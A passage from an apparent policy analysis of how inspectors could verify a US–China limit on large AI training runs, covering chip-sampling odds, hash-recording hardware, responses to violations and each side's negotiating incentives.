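Inspectors don't need to examine many chips. If a fraction f of the chips took part in a forbidden run, and each of those stored a hash from it, the probability that a random sample of n chips includes at least one is

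1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a country declares a million H100s and secretly uses 32,000 of them, or 3.2%, for a forbidden run. Inspectors who sampled 93 chips would have a 95% chance of catching it. If only half of those 32,000 chips had stored a hash, inspectors would need to sample 186 for the same chance.

The calculation covers only declared chips. If SemiAnalysis's estimate of the number of restricted Nvidia chips in China is right, and those chips are as fast as H100s, 3% to 4% of them would be enough for the three-month run. A credible agreement would therefore have to begin by counting existing chips, including smuggled ones that their owners would have to admit to having.

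Most of the system does not exist. Nobody has fitted the world's AI chips with tamper-resistant software that records hashes, and there is no joint chip register, trusted test site or inspectorate. The fifth step also needs more research, because two chips can round the same calculation differently and inspectors have to tolerate small discrepancies. Researchers have shown how to exploit that tolerance to forge records in an earlier scheme of this type.

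Even if the system worked, each country would have to trust the other's hardware. Chinese regulators have questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and they would have to accept American-designed software that records what a chip is doing. The US government would have to accept similar records from Huawei.

### Responding to a violation

Inspectors would have to find a violation early enough for the other country to respond. At the speed assumed above, Horinger's estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million, could do it in less than three days. Monthly visits would probably detect a forbidden run at the American site only after it had finished. Continuous monitoring would detect it sooner but would be much more intrusive.

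The injured country could resume its own training, impose sanctions or cut off supplies. The United States could stop chip exports, and China could restrict rare earths, metals that many industries need. China restricted them in 2025 in response to American tariffs, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). But Washington already withholds its best chips from China, so its threat to stop exports is weaker than it would be if China depended on regular deliveries.

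### How the lag and the chip controls affect both sides

American officials are more willing to talk because they think they are ahead. In April, Bessent estimated the US lead at three to six months, the Miami Herald reported. In May, he said he doubted there would be any AI discussions if China were leading.

Bessent also regards losing America's lead in AI as the worst outcome. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A negotiator with these priorities can accept an exchange of warnings much more easily than a limit that lets China catch up.

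Chinese state media and commentators instead say Washington asked for the talks because it fears that Beijing is gaining the upper hand, Asia Times reported. The talks alone don't show whether they are right, because the United States could want talks whether it was worried about its lead or confident in it.

How a treaty would affect each country depends on what it limits. Setting the same limit on computing operations for both would suit Beijing, because Chinese developers could catch up while American ones waited. Freezing each country's stock of chips would suit Washington, because the United States would keep its large advantage in computing power. China would have little reason to accept such a freeze while it is building its own chip industry.

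The chip controls make this harder to resolve. They give Washington something to offer in exchange for inspections, but they also encourage Chinese companies to hide smuggled chips and avoid American hardware that inspectors could trace more easily. One possible bargain would let China buy more American chips for data centres open to inspection. The H200 licences set a limited precedent, since they already require exporters to describe the buyer's security and its remote customers. But Washington would give up some of its advantage in computing power, and Beijing would have to accept foreign inspectors and greater dependence on an American supplier.
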